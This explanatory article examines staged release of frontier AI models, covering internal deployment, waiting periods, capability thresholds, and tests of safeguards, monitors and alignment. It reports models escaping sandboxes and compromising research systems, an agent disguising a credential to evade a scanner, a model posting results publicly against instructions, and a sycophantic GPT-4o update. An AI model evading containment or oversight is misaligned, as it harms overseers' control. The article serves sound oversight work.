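# Staged release of AI systems with independent evaluation at each stage

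## Releasing first and fixing later, and the staged alternative

Staged release introduces an artificial intelligence (AI) system in planned steps. A small group gets the system first, with limits on what it may do, and the developer widens access only after evidence from that step supports going further. In the full form, someone outside the company also checks the evidence. With most AI systems, developers have instead tested until they were satisfied, released the system widely and then corrected the faults that turned up in use. This approach, build-deploy-patch for short, came from ordinary software, where it works well enough that few people think of it as a choice. Developers, researchers and governments now disagree about whether it also suits frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

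### What releasing a model involves

The kind of AI model that powers a chatbot is a very large set of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection in a network loosely inspired by the brain, and together they determine what the model produces. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the developer first exposes the network to an enormous body of text, images and other data while an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights. This step, called pre-training, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with examples of good answers, rewards the outputs it wants and penalises those it does not, alternating between training and testing until the results meet its specification. Along the way, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint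 is already a usable model, so when a model counts as finished is partly a choice.

GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that joins several models to a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. When fixing a problem, a developer can very quickly change a filter or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's words), but changing a model's weights requires more training.

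The first people to use a new model are usually the developer's own staff. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that built it, for real work. This can be riskier than the small number of users suggests. Staff often use versions without the usual safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and they may let the model read private code, run programs on company servers or launch training runs, which customers of a public chatbot cannot do. The public also doesn't learn of faults through user reports, press coverage or outside research, as it does with a released product.

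Outside the company, a limited preview gives access to selected users, and general availability gives it to anyone who signs up or pays. In both cases the model normally stays on the developer's servers, and users reach it through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, limit each customer's use and cut off anyone's access. With open weights, the developer publishes the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it, retrain it or remove its safeguards.

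Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges these options on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Each move towards openness makes outside audit and research easier and control harder. Publishing the weights is the one irreversible step, because the developer cannot recall copies that others have made. After a preview, or even a public launch, it can still switch the model off or restore an older one. Developers don't always choose when their weights become public. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

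### The habit of patching

A company that sells software cannot test its program on every machine and with every user, so it releases the program, collects reports of what breaks and sends out patches. This became easier once programs moved to the web, because a fix on the company's servers reaches every user at once. For a photo-sharing site with a broken button, months of extra testing would cost more than the fault. Someone notices the button within a day, and an engineer fixes it before it does much harm.

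Computer security researchers have been more critical of the practice, which they nicknamed "penetrate and patch". McGraw (1998), in *Testing for security during development*, wrote that in commercial software a hired "tiger team" of friendly attackers broke into the system after release, and the company then patched the particular holes the team had used. He wanted engineers to apply analysis methods from software safety to the code itself. McGraw (2002), in *Building Secure Software*, added that late fixes cost more. He cited figures from the engineering firm TRW of over $10,000 for a fix made during testing or maintenance, against under $1,500 for a defect found during requirements, design or coding. *Data Protection and Security*, a set of teaching notes from the Middle East Technical University in Ankara, lists the standard complaints: developers can patch only the problems they know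 about, patches often introduce new problems or treat only a symptom, and many users never install them. *Patching is Not Security* (2014), from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, treats the very need for a patch as a failure.

McGraw's 2002 article was one half of a debate with Greg Hoglund, a security engineer and company founder, whose argument has held up well. Hoglund agreed that it was best to fix software during development, but he doubted that this could ever be enough. He argued that no laboratory can simulate the complexity of the real world, so developers can't explore in advance what failure really means. He thought temporary protections would always be useful because they gain time. The two men disagreed mainly about how much one can find out before release, and people now disagree about the same question with AI.

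Patching will probably work less well for AI models than for the code McGraw had in mind. When a conventional program misbehaves, an engineer can usually find the faulty lines and rewrite them. A model's behaviour comes from training on data, so it has no such lines, and a lasting correction usually requires further training, which may change other behaviour as well. TRW's cost ratio concerns hand-written code, so it does not apply to models. As with conventional software, releasing first and fixing later makes sense only if people notice the fault quickly, the fault does little harm in the meantime, and the correction reaches every copy.

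### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made the fullest case for learning through release, which it calls "iterative deployment". It made an early version of this case in its essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which argued for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can match people at all or most cognitive tasks. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one because it gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. In March 2025, the company set out its reasoning more fully in *How we think about safety and alignment*.

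The argument is roughly that AI capability grows through a continuous series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, so today's system is a weaker but representative version of tomorrow's, and its failures are both survivable and instructive. Theory and laboratory work cannot predict all of those failures, because people misuse and depend on a product in ways its makers did not think of. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and study it. The company also argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because holding systems back would mean the public met the technology later and in one larger jump.

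The case for releasing first and fixing later depends largely on models changing gradually between versions. If a model acquires a dangerous ability from one version to the next, experience with the older version offers little warning, and people who would misuse the ability may be the first to discover it. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem, describing lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. It also expects that some future models may carry unacceptable risks. For those, it suggests controlled settings, access for trusted users only, or releasing tools that the AI has developed instead of the AI itself.

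Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the essay's burden of proof tipped the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). He also accused the company of rewriting its history in the essay, which describes its early refusal to release GPT-2, a 2019 language model it later released in steps, as outsized caution. His point about the burden of proof is strong, because if a new model's dangers appear mainly in use, there will seldom be incontrovertible evidence of them before release, and a rule that requires such evidence will almost always favour releasing the model.

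The best evidence for iterative deployment came later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. When a limited group inside the company used it under monitoring, it behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the observed failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It concluded, as Hoglund would have, that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Yet the episode supports learning from use much better than it supports wide release. By OpenAI's own account, it could find the problems and pause because the deployment was limited and monitored.

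### One full cycle: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, at the time a main model in ChatGPT, is a complete and unusually well-documented example of build-deploy-patch. OpenAI published a short notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and on 2 May 2025 a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Sycophancy here means telling users what pleases them. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

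The problem began in training. Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, alongside changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

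The new version then went through review. It generally did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions that staff run before any user sees the model. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with subjects such as suicide and health. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. In-house experts also talked to the model. Some reported that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

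OpenAI had good numbers but a few uneasy staff, and it launched the model. It later described this as the wrong call. In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was following the automated tests and user trials over the experts' impressions. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the user trial failed. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just started using the same kind of rating as a reward in training. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore do well on those measures. A larger trial of the same design would probably have led to the same conclusion with more confidence.

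The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI spent the next two days watching usage and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the updated model as endorsing harmful things. Late Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the problem, and on Monday it began fully rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

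Defenders of build-deploy-patch can cite that timetable, since the company found the fault within days, still had the older version, and had no copies of the new weights circulating. But the company began monitoring closely only after every user had the update, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If it had held the rollout at a small fraction of users for those two days, it might have learned much the same thing, provided it looked at more than their ratings. A rollback also does nothing for people who have already acted on bad advice, and neither of OpenAI's accounts includes an estimate of how many did.

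Afterwards the company changed its process. It said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality faults as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch review. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for interested users to try some versions early, and promised to announce even small updates. Nearly all of these changes move work from after the release to before it.

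### What makes a release staged

In the strict sense, a release is staged when each step depends on evidence from the one before. Such a release has four parts: limited exposure, stated tests, an outside check and the power to stop. Solaiman, surveying practice up to 2022, used "gradual or staged release" more broadly, for any release in steps over a predetermined time, with the intervals set aside for research and monitoring. A release of that kind can continue to its last step whatever the research finds.

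Limited exposure caps the harm an undetected fault can do. Exposure includes both the number of users and what the model may do for them, since a hundred users of an agent with access to bank accounts may be a greater exposure than a million users of a chat window. Stated tests have pass marks that the developer writes down before seeing the results. They would have mattered in April 2025, when OpenAI had no agreed measure of the fault and had to weigh vague unease against favourable results. An outside check means that an independent evaluator, which the developer neither owns nor directs, examines the model or the evidence. Power to stop means that a named person or body can hold the release at its current stage or send it back a stage.

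Software companies already do something similar. CSIRO's *Continuous Deployment for RAI*, guidance on responsible AI from Australia's national science agency, recommends that operators give a new version to a subgroup of users first and run it alongside the old one. The canary rollout is a more automated variant. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a gradual increase in exposure with automatic acceptance criteria and automatic rollback triggers, such as alerts about leaked data or abnormal tool use by the model. This is good engineering, and it contains three of the four parts: limited exposure, explicit tests and a mechanism that can halt the process.

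The difference is who controls the measures and pass marks. In a canary rollout the developer sets both, and can relax them just before launch without anyone outside knowing. The method also works best for faults that show up quickly in the measures the developer has chosen. The flattering version of GPT-4o might have passed a canary rollout, because the measure that changed was user approval, and it rose. An outside evaluator might also have missed the problem, since it too would have had to think of testing for it. But with no product to launch, it would have had less reason to approve the model just because users liked it.

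Real arrangements often fall in between. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), published two months before the GPT-4o update, includes something under each of the four headings. The company could limit risky models to trusted users, and it would deploy only models it scored as "medium" risk or lower after safeguards. Outside groups, including the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research, helped with testing, and a committee of the company's board could delay a release. But OpenAI wrote the thresholds and was already revising them, and the power to delay stayed with its own board. The GPT-4o update also shows that a lot can escape the checks in such a framework, because OpenAI reserved outside testing for frontier models and risky new products, and it had expected this update to be fairly subtle.

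*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that the established schemes for staged and restricted access are all decisions developers make about their own interfaces. It proposes that regulators administer the access tiers instead. This is one of several options. A staged release does not strictly need government backing, but it needs at least one participant whose findings the developer cannot simply set aside.

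OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. In September 2026 it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would put a decision point well ahead of any release. In November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Until recently, outside evaluators had mostly tested models through external interfaces shortly before launch, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI. The paper recommends continuous assessment with access like an employee's, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear mechanisms for escalating a concern. Those mechanisms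 will matter because an assessor who can only publish may embarrass a company into delaying a model but cannot block its release.

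## The stages, from training to open weights

A frontier model can pass through six stages: training, internal deployment, limited preview, general availability, work as an autonomous agent and, for some models, publication of the weights. Developers skip stages or run several at once, for instance when a preview customer gets an agent with wide permissions while the public gets a chat window. The sequence is still useful for deciding where to place gates, because most steps give more people access or let the model do more, and make it harder for the developer to reverse mistakes.

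### Inside the company

During training, a few researchers and many automated programs run the model. A model that will write software or do research practises those tasks during reinforcement learning, so it executes code and uses tools well before it is finished. Developers therefore keep it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with few or no outside connections. The new danger at this stage is that the model escapes. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident in which models got past the controls that isolated them while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target that company.

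OpenAI's current rules, set out on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, divide a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and require a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. In the research stage, frontier training has no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually probe the containment for weaknesses. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). In August, OpenAI wrote that making its research environments more secure had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research.

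OpenAI has also built a central off switch, which it describes in *Control Room*. One system now connects every research job in which a model produces output, including practice runs for training, evaluations and data processing. Output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. It also stops if the system fails, so the models don't keep running unsupervised.

The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to halt. How long a fault lasts depends at least as much on how soon a monitor detects it and how long people take to agree that it matters. A halt also does not undo anything the model has already done outside its sandbox. The developer can easily reverse training by going back to an earlier checkpoint, but nobody can retrieve a copy of the weights that an intruder has taken.

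Internal deployment gives the company's staff access to the model. OpenAI calls for close monitoring at this stage, along with tests of alignment, the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend. Because the model can access the company's code and training runs, it could also shape its successors. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, warns that models could at some point sabotage AI research and align the next model to themselves, so that it would serve their aims instead of its developer's.

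A company can quickly cut off its own staff's access to a model, though by then its research may depend on the model. Undoing the work the model has already done will be much harder. Staff may have built on code the model wrote, its output may have gone into later training data, and it may have helped to make a successor.

### Outside the company

OpenAI classes any release beyond its own staff as external deployment, where its stated aim is to protect against misuse and misalignment at scale. These releases differ greatly in how much a developer can undo.

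In a limited preview, the developer knows who the users are. Customers use the model with their own data and systems, which no laboratory has reproduced in full, and some might leak, resell or misuse their access. The developer can close an account within minutes and ask the customer what happened, but it can't take back answers that customers have kept. The safety of a preview therefore depends heavily on whom the developer admits when the model is good at finding software flaws.

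Once a model is generally available, the developer no longer chooses who uses it. Some people sign up intending harm, and those whom the developer bans can return under other names. Minor faults also do more total damage because more people encounter them, as happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Reverting to an earlier model takes longer too. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o, and a business that has built a product on a model may not be able to switch that fast. Competitors can also train their own models on the model's answers, a practice called distillation, and those models keep working even if the developer switches off the original. The AI Futures Project attributes much of China's progress in AI to distillation of American models and to algorithms discovered in America.

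Developers can add permissions for autonomous agents at any of these points. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, and it may have access to email, files, a code repository or a payment account. Its mistakes can therefore take effect before anyone reviews them. Many safety controls check an agent's actions one at a time, blocking some and asking the user to approve others. These controls can miss a sequence of steps that each look acceptable but lead to a result no one would have approved. OpenAI found this approach inadequate for models that work alone for days. During internal use, one such model disguised a login credential to get it past a scanner that had blocked the model's first attempt.

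Revoking a permission takes moments once someone notices the problem, but a payment or a deleted file may be impossible to recover, and an email can't be taken back once someone has read it. A new permission should therefore have its own gate, even if the model and its users stay the same.

Once the weights are open, the developer can no longer supervise users or see what people connect the model to or retrain it to do. It can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone switch, and people who want the faulty or dangerous behaviour have a reason to keep the old one. Permanence also has benefits, since researchers can study the model closely and no company can take it away from people who rely on it. Evaluators at the last gate before publication have to judge the model without its safeguards, because others may run it that way.

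A leak or theft can move a model from any other stage to open weights, as happened to Stable Diffusion 12 days into its hosted release. The weights of a model in training are as easy to copy as those of a finished model. A developer that never plans to publish its weights still has to protect them from the first day of training, because a leak could bypass its later gates.

### Why a gate at public release comes too late

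If the first outside check comes at public release, a company can train a model, give it to staff and use it to build the next one before anyone else has examined it. The Hugging Face incident took place during internal testing, so a release review would have come too late. Release reviews also become easier to avoid as internal use becomes more valuable. A model may be worth more to its developer doing research in-house than as a product, and a company that keeps such a model to itself never faces a release review. Making that review stricter would give companies more reason to keep models internal.

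Public models already lag behind internal ones. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Jacob Brinton (2026) used a chart by METR to calculate the gap at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Between late February and late September 2026, the models available to most employees led the public ones by an average of about 5 points on the chart's capability index. Brinton proposes that companies use only publicly released models for internal research and development (R&D), which would require them to release a model before using it to build the next one.

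In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has long advocated risk assessments for commercially released models. He now wants the law to require them earlier, each time a company begins to train a new frontier model or to deploy it internally. OpenAI also wants safety documentation before frontier training continues, but it describes full safety cases as a goal. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

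Gates inside the company would still miss some dangers. Alek Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that thieves could steal a company's algorithmic discoveries and misuse them even if the company had never built a dangerous model. Staged release does not address such theft, which security measures would have to prevent. Westover also compares blocking only dangerous deployments to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. The risk of stopping too late is a reason to place gates early and leave a wide margin, but Westover would go further and slow the whole process down.

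### Waiting before internal use

One way to restrict internal deployment is to require a waiting period for each new model. Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) describes how such a rule might work. A legislature would set a minimum period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, during which the developer could use a new checkpoint only for safety testing.

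The process begins when the developer saves a checkpoint and sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, so the auditor can check later that the model in use is the one on file, without ever holding the weights. Filing the hash also starts a waiting period, during which only testers can use the checkpoint. If the wait is 10 days, a checkpoint A filed on 1 March stays in testing until 11 March. The developer may keep training the same weights in the meantime, and if this produces checkpoint B on 8 March, B gets its own hash and stays in testing until 18 March.

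Wang considered blocking the training of the next checkpoint as well, but decided against it because it would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. She also expected algorithms to keep improving while training was paused, which could make the next jump in capability larger.

The rule would apply to a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. It would exempt harmless models by setting an absolute minimum capability. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early, for one specific incident. The main example is an emergency in which a harmful model is already doing damage and the developer has just trained a patched model that could counter it. A standards body or the legislature would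 then confirm or revoke the permission.

Wang has not set the penalty or the time allowed for reviewing an emergency permission, and "substantially more capable" needs a measure that developers can't easily game. The wait might also start from an earlier checkpoint that is "sufficiently similar" to the final one, which would save time but require someone to judge similarity. She expects the wait to lengthen because some problems take longer to surface, such as those involving swarms of agents, long tasks or memory. A developer could still let the 10 days pass with very little testing, unless it had to show results at the end.

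The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer delay for a narrower set of uses. Companies could conduct AI R&D only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier, but could use newer ones for other work. Auditors would have to examine what a model was doing and decide whether it was AI R&D, which the group thinks is feasible with some practice. The group would prefer to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

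With this lag, companies would probably sell a model to the public months before using it to build its successor, reversing part of the usual sequence. Society would then learn what the model could do before it began to speed up research. But a company might release a model after using it less internally, since staff could not yet have tried it on the company's most demanding work. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Eli Lifland and Romeo, 2026) distinguishes lags that apply only inside the company from uniform lags that also apply outside it. A uniform lag would avoid this problem, but the public would no longer get the model before the company used it for research.

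Amodei has proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen that wait. Anthropic has already adopted its own 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). Like the AI Futures Project's lag, Anthropic's wait restricts work on future AI, whereas Wang's rule covers every internal use except safety testing.

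Forecasters expect these waits to slow AI progress only modestly. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Dewi Gould and J Bostock (2026) calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated that a 14-day wait would delay an earlier milestone, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, by about four weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 3.5 to 5 months. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so the second adds little independent support to the first. Lifland also says his estimates are very uncertain.

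If the forecasts are roughly right, two weeks of protected testing for every new model would delay AI progress by only about a month overall. This is rather encouraging for staged release, though people who want to slow AI down have reason to find it disappointing.

### When a changed model counts as a new one

Staged release requires knowing which system passed each evaluation. Developers change their models constantly, so repeating every stage after each change would soon halt their work. But requiring new evaluations only for newly named models would be easy to evade, because developers can update a model without renaming it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

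A hash shows only whether a model's weights have changed. Any fine-tune, meaning further training on a narrower set of examples, produces a new hash, whether it corrects the model's spelling or teaches it to find security holes. The hash stays the same when a developer changes the system prompt, gives the model a new tool, such as access to a bank account, or turns off the filter that blocked questions about weapons. A rule based only on hashes would therefore delay harmless fine-tunes while allowing dangerous new permissions immediately.

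Capability is a better guide to some of these changes. Wang's rule compares a checkpoint with the last model to complete its wait, so small improvements add up until they trigger a new test. If the auditor compared each version with the one just before it, a developer could make a long series of small improvements without ever triggering one. The GPT-4o update would probably still not have triggered a test, because making a model more flattering doesn't necessarily make it more capable.

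A test based on risk covers changes that a hash would miss, such as new tools. OpenAI must revise its safety reports if post-training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase its risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Under European Union rules, the company has also committed to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, which can pick up slow changes in how people use a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for risk assessment at any point in a model's life, using tests, outside research and monitoring after release. But the developer has to recognise that a change has raised the risk, and it may revise a report without taking the model back through a gate.

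A workable rule would probably define the approved system as the weights, system prompt, tools, safeguards and permitted users together. The developer would record all of them at approval and log every later change. Any change that gave the model more power or removed a protection would need a new approval before it took effect. Such changes would include any fine-tune that raised a dangerous capability, any tool that let the model act on outside systems, and the removal of a filter. For a small fine-tune or a reworded prompt, standard regression tests, which check that old faults have not come back, might be enough.

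Developers should be able to apply restrictions at once and have them reviewed afterwards. OpenAI's first remedy for GPT-4o's flattery was a new system prompt, and a strict rule about new versions would have left the fault in place until the review was done. Some changes don't fit neatly into either group. A fine-tune that makes a model refuse more requests may also make it less honest about why, and each of the changes behind the GPT-4o failure had looked beneficial by itself. The rule therefore has to cover combinations of changes as well as single ones.

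Rules of this kind are much harder to enforce once the weights are public. The person who fine-tunes an open model is usually not its developer and may be anonymous or in another country. A government could still require a company that sells a modified version to test it, but it has little power over someone who runs one at home.

### Going back a stage

The developer must be able to reverse a staged release by restoring an earlier version of the model, removing some of its permissions, returning it to a smaller group or stopping it altogether. Restoring an older version works only if the developer has kept it ready to run and still trusts it. If a newly discovered fault is also in the older version, narrowing access is the better response.

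When a company withdraws its newest model from customers, its staff may keep using that model or a stronger one. Anthropic rolled back its public model Claude Fable for part of 2026, and Brinton found that the average difference between internal and public models rose to 5.4 points when he accounted for that period. A fault that justifies a public rollback should at least prompt the company to reconsider internal use. The AI Futures Project suggests naming in advance a person with the authority to withdraw internal models that look too risky.

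Restoring access to a model deserves as much care as withdrawing it. Before OpenAI restored limited access to its long-running model, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. The test was sensible but narrow. A replay never reproduces the original conditions exactly, as OpenAI acknowledged, and it covers only faults that someone has already seen. Restoring access to a small, closely monitored group allows for faults that no one has seen yet.

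Rolling back a model does not undo the spread of anything that has already left the system. In another incident with the same model, OpenAI had told it to post the results of an experiment only to an internal channel, but the model got around its sandbox and posted them to a public site. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in a public competition cite the method. That leak was harmless and even useful to the other competitors, but a working cyberattack or a file of weights would have spread in the same way.

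## What a gate tests and how it decides

Reviewers at a gate have to judge what a model might do with more users or wider permissions, which nobody has observed yet. They need to know what the model can do, whether its safeguards hold under attack, and whether it behaves as intended when it has no reason to think anyone is watching. A good result on one of these can make up for a poor result on another. A model that can carry out a cyberattack may still be fit for release if its safeguards against criminal use are good enough, while a model that can't needs few such safeguards.

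### What the model can do

Developers define capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they must have stronger safeguards in place. METR proposed in 2023 that companies adopt safety policies with these thresholds, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, for cyberattack, and for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development, even if the company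 never plans to release it.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. In biology, a model is High if it helps a novice make a known threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 did. Fixing the baseline at 2021 keeps the threshold from rising as each new generation of AI comes into ordinary use.

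A capability test should measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI's testers therefore use a version that rarely refuses, run it at its highest settings, and give it the best scaffold they have (the software that supplies tools and manages the steps of a task). If the company plans to publish the weights, the testers should also fine-tune the model, since other people will.

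Most of these tests are automated. For each one, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical. Slower studies, which the company calls deep dives, check whether the model has really reached the level its automated scores suggest. They can include attempts by human experts, laboratory studies in biology and work by outside evaluators. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, which can conclude that the model has or has not reached High or Critical, or ask for a deep dive.

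Automated tests measure only a stand-in for the real danger. A model that fails simple hacking exercises almost certainly can't take over a defended company network, but one that solves them all might still fail in a real network. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats some tests as able to show that a model is below a threshold, but not that it has reached one. Once models solve all the exercises, such tests no longer rule anything out, and the company must either run an expensive study or make an assumption. OpenAI has at times treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence because it could not rule out the possibility. In December 2025, *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg item (Coulton, 2025), reported that the company was assuming its new models could pose a high risk.

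Testers can also miss a danger because it isn't on their list. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies catastrophic risk from AI, argues that any list of worrying scenarios and warning signs will be incomplete, perhaps fatally, because a very unfamiliar system can do things nobody could have expected. OpenAI's criteria set thresholds only for risks that the company can measure. This is sensible for a testing programme, but it leaves out serious dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure, which OpenAI lists separately for research.

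### Whether the safeguards hold

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models had been safe to deploy in the areas it tracks because of their own limitations. Once a model reaches the High capability level, the company can no longer rely on those limitations and needs evidence about its safeguards instead.

OpenAI's framework lists three claims a developer might make about malicious use. The first is that malicious users can't get dangerous help, because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a refusal. The second is that if they do get some, monitoring stops them before they cause unacceptable harm. The third is that the people with access are trustworthy enough not to seek such help. OpenAI says it will identify a way to measure how well each safeguard works and a level it must reach.

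To test refusals, a developer gives expert attackers a set of forbidden tasks and a period of time to attempt them however they like. The attackers report how many tasks they completed, how much effort each took and whether one trick worked on many tasks. Such a trick matters a lot because it can spread online within hours. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants outside assessors to attack its safeguards with "grey box" access. In security testing, this means the attackers know something about how the defences work, as a persistent criminal eventually would.

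To test a monitor, someone hides staged attacks among ordinary traffic and measures how many the monitor catches and how fast. Speed matters as much as the number caught. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system for monitoring models in research. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to slower, more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system picking up a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert was false, and if they can't, they should pause the activity. A model could therefore keep working for an hour after the system first picks up a concern. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which gives developers a financial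 reason to monitor less.

Safeguard tests fail mainly because real attackers have more time, more people and more ideas than any hired team. Retests can also make a narrow repair look broad. If the developer trains the model to resist the particular jailbreaks a team found and then has the same team retry them, the model will score very well, but the developer will learn little about whether it resists other jailbreaks. Each result also applies to only one set of users. In a preview, the developer can rely partly on the customers being trustworthy, but at general availability it must rely entirely on refusals and monitoring.

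At this point the developer produces a Safeguards Report, which sets out each route to severe harm, the protections against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or call for stronger safeguards or different conditions of release. Changing the conditions is useful in a staged release because a model whose protections are too weak for public release may be acceptable for another three months of preview.

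### How the model behaves when nobody seems to be watching

A model can also cause harm without any malicious user. In an alignment audit, investigators look for signs that a model pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. They typically build simulated workplaces in which cheating, deception or ignoring a restriction would help the model finish its task. They then review its actions and its chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before acting. Some audits also examine the network's internal activity or the training data. The investigators report a rate for each kind of misbehaviour, a collection of worrying transcripts and their judgement of what these results mean.

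Judging why a model misbehaved is often the hardest part. A model that deletes a file it should have kept may have misunderstood the instruction, taken a shortcut its training happened to reward, or tried to hide evidence. OpenAI has proposed that outside assessors examine, among other questions, whether its training methods reward deception or getting around restrictions. Tracing misbehaviour to training can help assessors distinguish an accident from a tendency that will recur in other situations.

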